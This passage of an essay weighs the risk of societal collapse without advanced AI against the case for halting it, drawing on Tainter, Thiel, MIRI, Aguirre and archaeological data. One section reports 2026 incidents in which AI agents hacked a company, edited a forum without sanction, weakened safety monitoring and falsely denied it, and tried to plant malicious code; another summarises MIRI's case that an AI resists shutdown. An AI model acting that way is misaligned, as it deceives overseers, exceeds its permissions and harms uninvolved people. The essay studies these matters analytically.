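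Ashby thought people could build regulators better than themselves. In his example, a water bath's temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 choices between warmer and cooler. If its owner can build a thermostat by making 1,000 two-way choices, each one replaces about 36 corrections. He ends by asking whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. He presents this as an exciting possibility, and doesn't say that society will break down without it.

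It also matters who the regulator is. One person trying to run a country would fall far short of what the law requires, but in practice millions of people respond to different problems at once. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam, in *Human Civilization II*, argues that an organisation under strict hierarchical control can't behave in a more complex way than the person at the top, and he thinks organisations are moving away from hierarchy for this reason. In his view, civilization is now more complex than any individual and no individual can understand it, yet it protects its members from many dangers. Atreides quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's remark that no single mind has all the data about an economy. Hayek's own conclusion was that markets are valuable because prices coordinate people without anyone needing all the data.

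These pieces together make the strongest version of the complexity argument, though none of the writers quite combines them. The number and speed of disturbances keep rising. Dividing the work among more people helps, but they then spend more time coordinating, and each is still limited by a human brain. Simplifying is dangerous because nobody knows what depends on what. Only a regulator whose capacity can grow with the problem will keep up, and no human institution is one. The argument depends most on this last claim, which is open to question because markets and scientific communities have grown enormously without anyone at the centre understanding them.

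### Innovations at ever shorter intervals

A result about cities offers a different reason to think human problem-solving will fall behind. *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (Bettencourt, West and colleagues, 2007) compares cities of different sizes and finds that measures of wealth and invention grow faster than population, roughly as N^1.2, where N is the number of inhabitants. A city twice as large therefore produces about 2.3 times as much. Infrastructure such as roads and cables grows more slowly than population, roughly as N^0.8.

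They then asked what would happen if a city used this extra output to grow. Leaving out the cost of upkeep, the equation is

dN/dt = aN^1.2

where a is a constant. The growth rate per inhabitant is aN^0.2, which rises by about 15 percent with every doubling of the population. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, and the population would become infinite at a definite date. Since no city has infinite resources, growth must stall or collapse before then, unless a major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new cycle. But the new cycle starts from a larger population, so it runs out sooner. In the model, the length of a cycle is proportional to 1/N^0.2.

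Suppose the first cycle lasts 100 years and the population grows tenfold in each cycle. The next cycles last about 63, 40 and 25 years. However many innovations people make, the cycles add up to only about 270 years, and towards the end innovations have to come every year, then every day. If human inventors can't keep up that pace, perhaps machines could for a while. The result could therefore be used to argue for advanced AI, though Bettencourt, West and colleagues don't make that argument.

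The result applies only to a population that keeps growing faster than exponentially. A city whose population levels off no longer needs innovations at ever shorter intervals, though it may need some for other reasons. And no inventor, human or artificial, could keep up forever, because the model eventually requires infinitely many innovations in a finite time. Taken literally, the model therefore supports ending this kind of growth more than it supports speeding up invention.

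### Institutions that depend on growth

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, worries that the world outside computing has hardly changed since about 1970, whereas Homer-Dixon thinks the world is changing too fast for people to manage. In an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, quoted at length in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), Thiel says that ships, trains, cars and planes kept getting faster from 1750 to 1970, and then progress slowed in most fields. He expects society to unravel if growth doesn't return, because "all of our institutions are predicated on growth".

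Public debt shows how an institution can depend on growth. Suppose a government owes an amount equal to one year's national income, pays 3 percent interest, and borrows only to pay that interest. If the economy also grows by 3 percent a year, the debt stays at one year's income indefinitely. If growth stops and the interest rate doesn't fall, the debt doubles relative to income in about 23 years. The government then has to raise taxes, cut spending or default, even though it is no more wasteful than before.

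Thiel is more concerned with how stagnation affects people's behaviour. In UnHerd's *Peter Thiel on the dangers of progress* (2022), he says that when growth stops, institutions that depend on it start to lie and become "sociopathic". He agrees with his interviewer that much of the ideological conflict in universities is really a contest among too many academics for too few posts. He defines the middle class as people who expect their children to do better than they did, so by his definition there is no middle class without growth. The forum post *EA as Antichrist* restates his argument that stagnation leads people to fight over limited resources, that AI looks like the only source of technological growth in the near future, and that people should therefore accept somewhat more risk from new technologies in return for growth.

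This explains how a society could go from stagnation to breakdown, which falling returns alone do not explain. But Thiel doesn't claim that stagnation must lead to breakdown. In the 2025 interview he allows that a static, feudal society may be possible, though it would be nothing like the United States of the past two centuries. New Savanna asks whether the dependence on growth is a law of nature or an accident of history. If it is an accident, people could in principle redesign pensions, budgets and universities for a world without growth. Thiel says in UnHerd that nobody knows how to make such a society work.

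He is also far from sure that AI is the remedy. In June 2025 he guessed that it was about as important as the internet in the late 1990s, which he thinks may have added 1 percent a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. He doubted that this would be enough to end the stagnation. He calls AI "the only thing we have", but says he would rather have progress in several fields at once. When UnHerd asked what to change, he named zoning laws and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States. If reforming those would restore growth, a society could do without advanced AI.

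Matthew Barnett, who argued in the 2023 debate that a pause might become permanent, compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology among many, but pausing it would have threatened progress in most of the others. He makes the comparison because simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more, and most innovation would then come from AI.

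The comparison between halting AI and banning electricity in 1880 shows how much people could lose from a halt, but it doesn't by itself show that a halt would risk breakdown. People in 1880 lit their homes with gas and oil and ran their factories on steam, all of which would have kept working under a ban. Their descendants would have been much poorer than they might have been, without ever knowing it. A ban would have threatened the society of 1880 itself only if its institutions could not survive slower growth, which is Thiel's claim.

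### Other dangers that AI might remove

Another argument is that the world without advanced AI is dangerous in ordinary ways, and that AI might make it safer. This argument does not depend on societies becoming more complex or relying on growth.

Alexander has put numbers on this. In 2023 he estimated the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, and the chance that a world without AI ends in death or Venezuelan-style ruin within a century at more than 50 percent. If the yearly chance were constant, 50 percent over a century would be about 0.7 percent a year. He normally doesn't worry much about stagnation or decaying institutions, because he expects technology to transform the situation before they become critical. Apart from AI, the only technology he can think of that might do so is genetic enhancement, which he thinks governments would find even easier to ban. That is his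 reason for accepting premise (3), that nothing else will come to the rescue in time. (Whether the evidence supports his estimate is a separate question.)

Bostrom thinks that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably does what people intend, could warn of the consequences of major decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. He also expects the danger from other technologies to grow, but he mentions this only briefly and does not quantify it.

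The case is strongest for engineered pandemics. A halt on AI would not stop progress in biology, so making a dangerous pathogen would probably keep getting cheaper, and one small group might be enough to release it. The halt would also withhold more advanced AI, which might be the best defence. A halt on more capable models could still leave in use the software that already helps attackers. Atreides cites an experiment in which a drug-discovery program produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours, after researchers set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it.

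A related argument is that economic growth itself protects societies. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that existential risk first rises and then falls as a society gets richer, because richer people value their lives more and spend more on safety. In Bostrom's summary, humanity is living through a "time of perils" in which it can already build technologies that might destroy it but is still too poor to spend much of its income on preventing that. Faster growth may raise the risk in the short run, but it gets people through the dangerous period sooner.

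If the dangerous period lasted 100 years at a risk of 0.5 percent a year, the total risk would be about 39 percent. If growth were twice as fast and the period lasted only 50 years, the total would be about 22 percent, provided the yearly risk stayed the same. But some dangers come with each new invention, however many years pass. If the period contains ten dangerous inventions, people face all ten at either pace, and faster growth leaves them less time to prepare for each. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that stagnation is dangerous than for the claim that people should hurry to build advanced AI, the most dangerous of these inventions.

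### Stagnation as lost potential

A 2025 essay addressed to longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, treats permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The essay argues that without advanced AI, people will probably never settle other star systems or end material scarcity. They might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well off as people in this century, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them all. If a good future would achieve half of humanity's potential and this one would achieve a ten-millionth of one percent, then by the essay's reasoning the loss is almost as great as if everyone had died this century.

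This argument concerns lost potential rather than breakdown. It even counts against the arguments from breakdown, because it assumes that a society without advanced AI could last 100,000 years, which would be impossible if societies had to grow or fall apart.

It also applies only to a permanent halt. Someone who cares about the next billion years would lose very little of that time to a fifty-year delay, and might gladly accept the delay for a small reduction in the chance of extinction. So the essay gives longtermists a reason to oppose a permanent ban, or a pause likely to become one, but little reason to hurry.

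### How much depends on Tainter

If historians and economists disproved Tainter's claim that added complexity generally brings diminishing returns, the fear of an engineered pandemic and the longtermist argument about lost potential would be unaffected. Alexander would lose a possible explanation for part of the institutional decay he fears, but he could point to other causes, such as falling fertility.

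Homer-Dixon's theory would be weakened more, because it has the same structure as Tainter's. In it, engineers and officials solve problems by adding parts, and each scientific advance costs more than the one before. If research did not get more expensive, a society could close its ingenuity gap by training more scientists. Atreides relies less on falling returns, because he believes there is a limit to human comprehension. A system could work well until it passed that limit and then go wrong, without a long decline beforehand. Ashby's law is mathematical and would still hold, but it doesn't determine how many disturbances a society faces or how many resources each new response takes.

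The result about cities fits badly with Tainter's theory. He argues that societies get into difficulty because each addition of complexity brings less benefit than the one before. In the cities, output per person rises with size, and growth becomes too fast to sustain. Both could be true, since size and complexity are different, but evidence for one claim doesn't support the other.

Thiel's fear of stagnation does not depend on Tainter's argument either, since he blames the slowdown mainly on culture and regulation. In UnHerd he explicitly prefers this explanation to the view that people have run out of ideas, though by 2025 he gave both as causes. But the claim that only AI can end the stagnation would be harder to defend without Tainter. If bad rules and timid institutions slowed progress, reform might restore it, but if the easy discoveries are gone, reform would bring only a temporary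 improvement, and the case for AI as a new kind of problem-solver would be much stronger.

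## The case for halting or slowing AI despite the cost

The arguments for needing advanced AI mostly depend on it doing what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built with today's methods would not. In a passage of their book that Lawfare quotes, they predict that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if any group builds one using anything like current techniques. If they are right, premise (4) is false, because an AI that killed everyone could not restore the returns on complexity. Other writers support similar policies based on milder predictions.

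### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights billions of times so that the model gives better answers. Engineers design the procedure, but they can't tell from the finished weights how the model will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant without knowing much about DNA or photosynthesis.

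They argue that training a system to behave well doesn't give it the aims its developers had in mind. Natural selection favored people who ate energy-rich food, which led humans to evolve a taste for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might develop an odd preference that happened to coincide with approval during training. If it gained more power over its surroundings, it might satisfy that preference in ways unrelated to human welfare.

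*The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, argues that an AI with the wrong aims would be deadly. A system that can carry out a project lasting months has to work around obstacles, just as the chess program Stockfish constantly changes its plans but keeps trying to win. People who want to switch the system off or change its goal are also obstacles. It needs no survival instinct to resist them, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. Energy, materials and control are useful for almost any goal, so a superintelligence indifferent to people would take the resources they need to live, or make the planet uninhabitable with waste heat from its industry.

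MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking at 10,000 times human speed, or about two centuries of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer.

The most doubtful part of this argument is the step from slightly wrong aims to human extinction. People invented sucralose, but most people also love their children, which is close to what natural selection favored. Developers can also choose what they train on and retrain a model if they don't like the results. MIRI answers that most possible goals leave no room for human beings, and that nearly all of them would give an AI a reason to get rid of rivals. But training doesn't pick goals at random from all the possible ones, so this answer doesn't show how far a trained system's goals would be from the ones its developers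 intended.

Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that developers would get only one try at superintelligence, so they could not correct such mistakes as they appeared. He gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which engineers could update by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact and could not send a fix. NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapors had leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. Tests on the ground could not have fully reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky thinks that tests on AI too weak to take over will similarly miss failures that appear only in AI strong enough to do so.

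The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has objected that people can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before that point. Another, Sam Marks, expects AI systems to attempt deception before they are any good at it. Yudkowsky accepts that early failures teach something and doubts that they teach enough. So they disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and stories about space probes can't settle that. (Viking 1 and its twin were NASA's first Mars landers. Both landed safely and worked for years.)

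MIRI wants a halt until there is a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built without disaster, which it says could easily take several generations of researchers. The argument from breakdown applies to a halt that long, so MIRI can't reply, as Alexander can, that a short pause adds little risk. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people must have superintelligence now or never, and points out that narrowly focused AI could speed up medical research in the meantime. But his examples concern disease and ageing, and he doesn't discuss failing institutions. MIRI also argues for stopping early because shutting down the most advanced systems will become more costly as the economy comes to depend on AI. If so, the longer a halt is delayed, the more likely it is to cause a breakdown itself.

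### What the 2026 incidents show about control

During 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, repeatedly acted on the live internet in ways their developers had not intended. In one case, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use much more closely.

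Outside researchers documented another case, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI replied that it was past time to set standards for disclosing such incidents. Fortune later reported that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October. ABC News reported two more that month, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

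The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. AISI says it was testing agents under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off (*Incident Report*, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

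AISI replayed the scenario for an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This fits MIRI's warning that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. Anthropic found two recurring faults in incidents involving its own models. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

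The incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably keep present systems within their instructions and sometimes don't notice when they have failed. It is much less clear how often this happens. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI, relies mostly on what companies chose to report and can't rule out much worse cases. More reassuringly, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four leading models. Newer Claude models also attacked less often in AISI's replay, but they more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

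These incidents don't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. AISI had turned off some of the safeguards, and its agents were recklessly pursuing a task that people had set them and showed no sign of a secret plan. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to good behavior in weak systems, because a system with no chance of taking over has every reason to behave. By the same reasoning, bad behavior in weak systems is weak evidence of what a strong one would do. The incidents are better evidence about the developers, who would have to be far more careful than this to get a superintelligence right on the first try.

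### Tools in place of autonomous general AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for stopping one kind of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and encouraging the rest. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent but only in one field, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but has little autonomy. Aguirre would let companies keep building powerful systems that lack at least one of the three traits but block systems that have them all, chiefly by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train and run a model.

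Aguirre argues that even if developers kept AI from having the wrong goals, AGI could concentrate power in a few companies, put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach, and push rival countries towards war. Automating most mental work would also quickly upend many of the systems that civilization runs on. That would itself be close to a breakdown, so on his account a halt might prevent one.

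He also answers premise (3) by arguing that tool AI could speed up science and medicine, make institutions more effective and help people govern themselves, so a society that gave up AGI would still have a growing supply of solutions. But tools leave people in charge, and Atreides and Homer-Dixon think the limits of the human mind are a large part of the trouble. Those limits would matter a great deal for a system that no human can understand, but they hardly matter in a dispute like the one over the Colorado River, where officials understand the problem and can't agree who should give way.

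Aguirre's line has also become harder to draw. In March 2025, he could write that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. The agents in the 2026 incidents could already pursue elaborate plans without supervision, so his limits might have to apply to systems that companies have already built. He accepts that humanity may one day choose to build more independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

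### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because others will pay for her work.

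If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink, so people have less influence as customers. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, while the companies that earn those profits can spend some of that money on influencing the rules. In the milder version, people stay rich but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is growing fast.

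This complicates premise (4). In Tainter's theory, a government that asks too much of its people eventually loses them and their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that past systems tended to collapse if they failed to support basic human needs, because they relied on people. An automated state would not rely on people in this way, so advanced AI might protect a society from collapse by making its people unnecessary. Premise (4) would then be true, but the people would be worse off than if it were false.

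The argument supports slowing AI more clearly than halting it. Kulveit and colleagues call for research and new forms of governance, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Existing AI may already be good enough to begin it, in which case a ban on better models would only delay it. Governments might do more good by giving every citizen a share of AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but expect the companies to use their growing power against measures that limit them.

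### The argument from asymmetry

Someone who accepts that a halt would raise the chance of societal collapse can still support one on the ground that a mistaken halt would be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to continue. A government can end a delay that turns out to be pointless, and new societies have formed after past collapses. But if continued development produced a superintelligence that resisted being switched off, a government couldn't recall it, and humanity couldn't recover if it caused extinction.

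The case for waiting is also stronger if people expect to learn more about the risk in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that the transition risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 40 percent. Launching now then carries an average risk of 21 percent. If ten years of research would reveal which figure is right, a society could wait and launch only in the good case, which would lower the overall transition risk to 1 percent. At a background risk of 0.5 percent a year, the wait would add about 5 percent. The total would be about 6 percent instead of 21, even though the research in this example doesn't make AI any safer.

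Waiting has two drawbacks. In the bad case, the society must keep waiting while the background risk adds up. And if the only real test of a superintelligence is to launch it, as Yudkowsky argues, ten years of research may not reveal which case the society is in.

Holly Elmore, an activist who has led protests for a pause, thinks Alexander neglected the possibility that alignment is impossible. In her reply to his 2023 piece, she said that most people who ask for a pause want a long one. Researchers might use it to solve alignment and governments to write effective rules, and if alignment turns out to be impossible, people would at least still be alive. She thought this possibility especially important for Alexander to consider because he expects civilization to decline without AI. If nobody can ever make advanced AI safe, it can't rescue a declining society, and the choice is between decline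 and something worse. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes AI will be aligned. But people may never find out whether safe AI is impossible or just difficult, and they would have to decide each year whether to keep waiting.

A delay may be harder to end than the asymmetry suggests, since Barnett and Bostrom both fear that a temporary ban could become permanent. Even then, people would still be alive who could repeal it, unless their society collapsed first and they could not rebuild.

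### Whether survivors could rebuild

Sienicki and Sienicki call a collapse irreversible if it permanently destroys the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future for civilization, even if people survive. They add that recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies. A world of small towns with schools, clinics and some electricity might therefore count as a recovery, even if its people never settled other star systems.

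One common reason to doubt that survivors could get much further is that fuel would be harder to reach. England's first industrialists could start with shallow coal, but survivors of a modern collapse would find much of the easiest coal and oil already gone, and they would need machines and fuel to reach the rest. If Tainter is right that the next collapse would be global, no working industrial country would be left to sell them those machines or that fuel.

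Survivors of a collapse would have some advantages over the first industrialists, though. Companies still dig coal from open pits in places such as Wyoming and eastern Australia. The ruins of cities would contain huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium, and some books and working machines would survive. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it does in parts of Brazil's steel industry, and rivers can drive generators. Distance might be a worse problem than scarcity, because without modern transport, coal in Wyoming would be of little use to farmers in Bengal. A slow and patchy recovery seems more likely than none, but this conclusion is weak because no global industrial civilization has ever collapsed, let alone rebuilt.

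Whether a halt is the better choice depends partly on how likely a collapse is to be permanent. In the earlier illustration, a halt raises the chance of collapse by ten percentage points and lowers the chance of extinction by five. If a fraction u of collapses are permanent, the halt adds 10u points to the chance of permanent loss, meaning extinction or permanent collapse, and removes five. By that measure, halting is better as long as u is below one half.

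That sum leaves out the people, possibly billions, who would die in a collapse from which others recovered. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because it harms the people alive at the time will see little difference between a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this difference was much greater than the one between peace and a disaster that kills 99 percent, because extinction also takes away everything later generations would have had. The asymmetry is much stronger for people who agree with him.

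Recovery from a collapse might also only postpone the danger from AI. A civilization that rebuilt would eventually invent computers again, and it might then face the transition to advanced AI without today's safety research. Only the extra risk in that later transition counts against a halt, since the present world would have to go through one too. A full collapse would probably delay the transition for generations, because advanced chips need factories and supply chains that would be among the last things to return.

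A decline that stops short of collapse is more worrying in this respect. Poor and frightened governments might still have data centers, but less money for safety research and less trust in one another's promises. The most desperate of them could then end the halt with a rushed launch. But hardship might also make people warier of new technology. MIRI already considers the present standard low, describing the industry's efforts so far to align superintelligence as minimal.

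## What the record of past collapses shows

Tainter's two premises are that societies solve problems by adding complexity and that the returns on complexity fall. Both are claims about the past, so they can be tested against the historical record, though the evidence is fairly thin. Archaeologists can often tell that a palace burned or that people left a valley, but they can seldom tell what resources it took to run the palace or what its subjects got in return.

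### Whether any evidence could count against Tainter

The social anthropologist Edmund Leach attacked Tainter's book in *Sudden Losses of Complexity*, a 1988 review for the London Review of Books. He thought that Tainter had defined collapse and complexity in terms of each other, so that collapse meant a loss of complexity by definition, and had then presented this as a discovery. He also thought the cases were badly chosen. Tainter discusses ancient states from China to Peru but ignores Classical Greece, Japan, Southeast Asia and most of China's later history. Leach saw little reason to compare Rome with Chaco Canyon, a cluster of ruins in New Mexico, unless one already assumed they were examples of the same thing.

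Leach's most telling example is the Harappan civilization of the Indus valley. Early in the book, Tainter describes it as a highly centralised society, but near the end he reports that current research points to several independent states. Leach thought Tainter should have left Harappa out. The bigger problem is that the new finding didn't change the theory. If falling returns can explain the end of one centralised state and the end of several small ones equally well, the archaeology does little to support the explanation.

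Leach goes too far in calling the theory circular, though. Tainter's definition of collapse doesn't mention returns, and a society can lose its complexity while the returns on it are still high, as when a volcano buries a thriving city-state. So the theory could be false, but this is very hard to show because nobody has measured the returns and Tainter allows for so many exceptions. He says a new source of energy can delay a collapse and a strong neighbour can prevent one. Where neither applies, he calls collapse "a mathematical likelihood, requiring little more than sufficient passage of time", in a passage that Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026) quotes. A society that survives despite falling returns may therefore not have had enough time to collapse.

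Paul Arbair (a pen name) defends Tainter in that essay. He replies to critics like Leach that a book can have academic faults and still be right. He also accepts that a few years of news can't confirm or refute a theory about long periods. That is fair, but it leaves past societies as almost the only test of the theory.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem than the circularity. The three societies that Tainter examined in detail all collapsed, so they can't show whether falling returns are less common in societies that survived. If researchers found falling returns in twenty societies that collapsed and also in eighty that survived, the finding would be useless for telling which societies are in danger. Tainter needs the comparison with survivors more than most theorists do, because he thinks returns fall in nearly every complex society sooner or later.

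Leach also objected to Tainter's use of his research on the Kachin people of Burma. Tainter had cited it as evidence that even simple societies collapse when political expansion brings too little benefit to ordinary people. Leach denied having argued this. He said most of the egalitarian Kachin communities were larger than the hierarchical ones, and that they were not a collapsed form of them. This hardly matters for Rome, but it removes one of the two simple societies on Tainter's list.

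### Collapse or transformation

Other critics doubt that collapse is as common, or as complete, as Tainter supposed. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a book of essays written mainly in reply to Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. The contributors stress how much survived. People left the Maya cities of the southern lowlands, but Chichen Itza, farther north, flourished afterwards, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Guy Middleton argues in *Understanding Collapse* (2017) that collapses usually brought down a government, or a group of governments, rather than a people or its culture. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned in about 1200 BC, people there still spoke Greek and worshipped Zeus.

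Tainter could accept nearly all of this. His definition is about institutions and specialised work, and the Greeks lost their palace administrations, their scribes and, for about four centuries, writing. That is a huge loss of complexity even if every farmer survived. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins made a similar reply about Rome in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). In Britain, for example, people stopped using coins and the potter's wheel in the fifth century, which seems too severe a loss to call a "transformation".

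The critics have a stronger case on speed. Tainter's definition requires a society to lose much of its structure within a few decades. One after another, the southern Maya cities stopped putting up dated monuments between about 760 and 909. Each city may have fallen quickly, but the region took some 150 years, which looks more like a decline by Tainter's standard. The geographer Karl Butzer compared five Old World cases in *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012) and concluded that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt.

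Butzer also pointed out that Western Europe went through repeated environmental crises between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries and responded with inventions and more intensive farming, without any central plan. Tainter could save his theory by calling these inventions offsets, but the theory would then fit Europe's recovery as easily as Rome's fall.

Whether a collapse was bad for the people who lived through it is a separate question. The inequality of some ancient states fits Tainter's view that many of their subjects had good reason to let them collapse. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) cites a calculation that the late Western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the greatest wealth inequality theoretically possible.

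### Resources, solidarity and elites

Even where a society clearly did collapse, there are many possible explanations other than falling returns. One of the most popular is that the society used up its soil, timber or water. Roman objects that societies create administrations and invent things largely to cope with shortages, so a shortage should first make a society more complex. This supports premise (1), but it doesn't rule out depletion, because a society that has coped with earlier shortages may still face a worse one.

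Other theories attribute collapse to causes inside the society. In 1377 the historian Ibn Khaldun argued that a ruling group's solidarity, which he called asabiyya, fades as its leaders lose touch with ordinary people, until a more united group from the edge of the realm takes power. Arnold Toynbee thought that civilizations grow while a creative minority solves their problems, and break down when that minority runs out of ideas and rules by force. Roman objects to theories of class conflict and bad rulers because every society has both, so they can't explain why a collapse came when it did. Tainter set such theories aside for much the same reason.

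Every society has some conflict, but the amount varies, and Peter Turchin's structural-demographic theory tries to explain what makes it rise. The theory grew out of the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on the breakdown of early modern states in England, France, Turkey and China. It holds that population growth pushes down wages, and that the number of people who expect to join the elite outgrows the number of positions. Those left out compete more fiercely, and some turn against the government, which is also running out of money. Researchers can check at least part of the theory for countries with good archives, using records of wages and state debts.

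Researchers have not tested structural-demographic theory very often. The theory is part of cliodynamics, a field Turchin founded that tests mathematical models of history against data. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in the field. Structural-demographic theory was the largest topic, at 27.6 percent of the works, but researchers applied it to new cases more often than they tested it. In 2010 Turchin predicted growing political instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade, and he later judged that this had come true. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos remark that one good forecast can't validate a whole research program.

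Luke Kemp, who studies global risks, makes inequality central to his account of collapse in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He prefers the word "Goliath" to "civilization" for societies in which a few people dominate the rest by violence or the threat of it. According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, he thinks the features that make such a state look strong, like autocracy, also make it vulnerable. *The People's History of Collapse*, a forum post, summarises him as concluding that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient.

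These theories are often hard to tell apart in practice. If a court doubles its spending and the peasants get nothing for it, Tainter would see a falling return on complexity and Kemp would see exploitation. But the theories suggest different remedies. If Kemp is right, a society could protect itself by sharing wealth and power more widely, which doesn't require advanced AI.

### Complexity along a single dimension

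When Leach made these criticisms, hardly anyone had measured complexity across many societies. The Seshat databank now makes this possible. It contains information on hundreds of past polities (independent political units ranging from groups of villages to empires).

In 2018 Turchin and colleagues used 51 variables to compare 285 polities from 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. They combined the variables into nine measures, including population, territory, layers of administration, writing and money. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures on which the polities differ most. One combination captured 77 percent of the variation, and all nine measures increased with it. Polities with more people also tended to have more officials, better roads and more developed writing. Polities' scores on this combination almost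 always rose with time.

This answers part of Leach's objection, because it lets researchers measure complexity without waiting for a society to lose it. But it is not evidence for diminishing returns over any rival theory, because none of the nine measures records the resources complexity required or whether it left anyone better off.

It also doesn't explain why complexity grew. When Turchin and colleagues tested 17 possible causes in 2022, they found the most support for more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Tainter could say that larger states solved the problem of mounted raiders. But in many cases the larger state was doing the raiding, and the added complexity solved nothing for the people it conquered. Premise (1) is therefore probably true of a lot of growth in complexity, but not all of it.

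The data are also in some doubt. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a study by several of Seshat's founders on whether complex societies came before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos recount that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the researchers had treated the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. When critics used only the observed data, the result reversed. Measures such as population are less prone to this error, but archaeologists still have to estimate many of them. The single dimension may also be too simple. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) sorted 271 past societies from an improved version of the data and found two broad types.

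### Writing and money as thresholds

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), Shin, Price and colleagues used the same data to study the order in which different kinds of complexity grew. They think the two types are largely an artefact of the databank, because its record for each region begins at a different date and level of development. They were more interested in the second combination of measures, which accounts for only 6 percent of the variation. A polity scores higher on it the more advanced its writing, texts and money are for its size.

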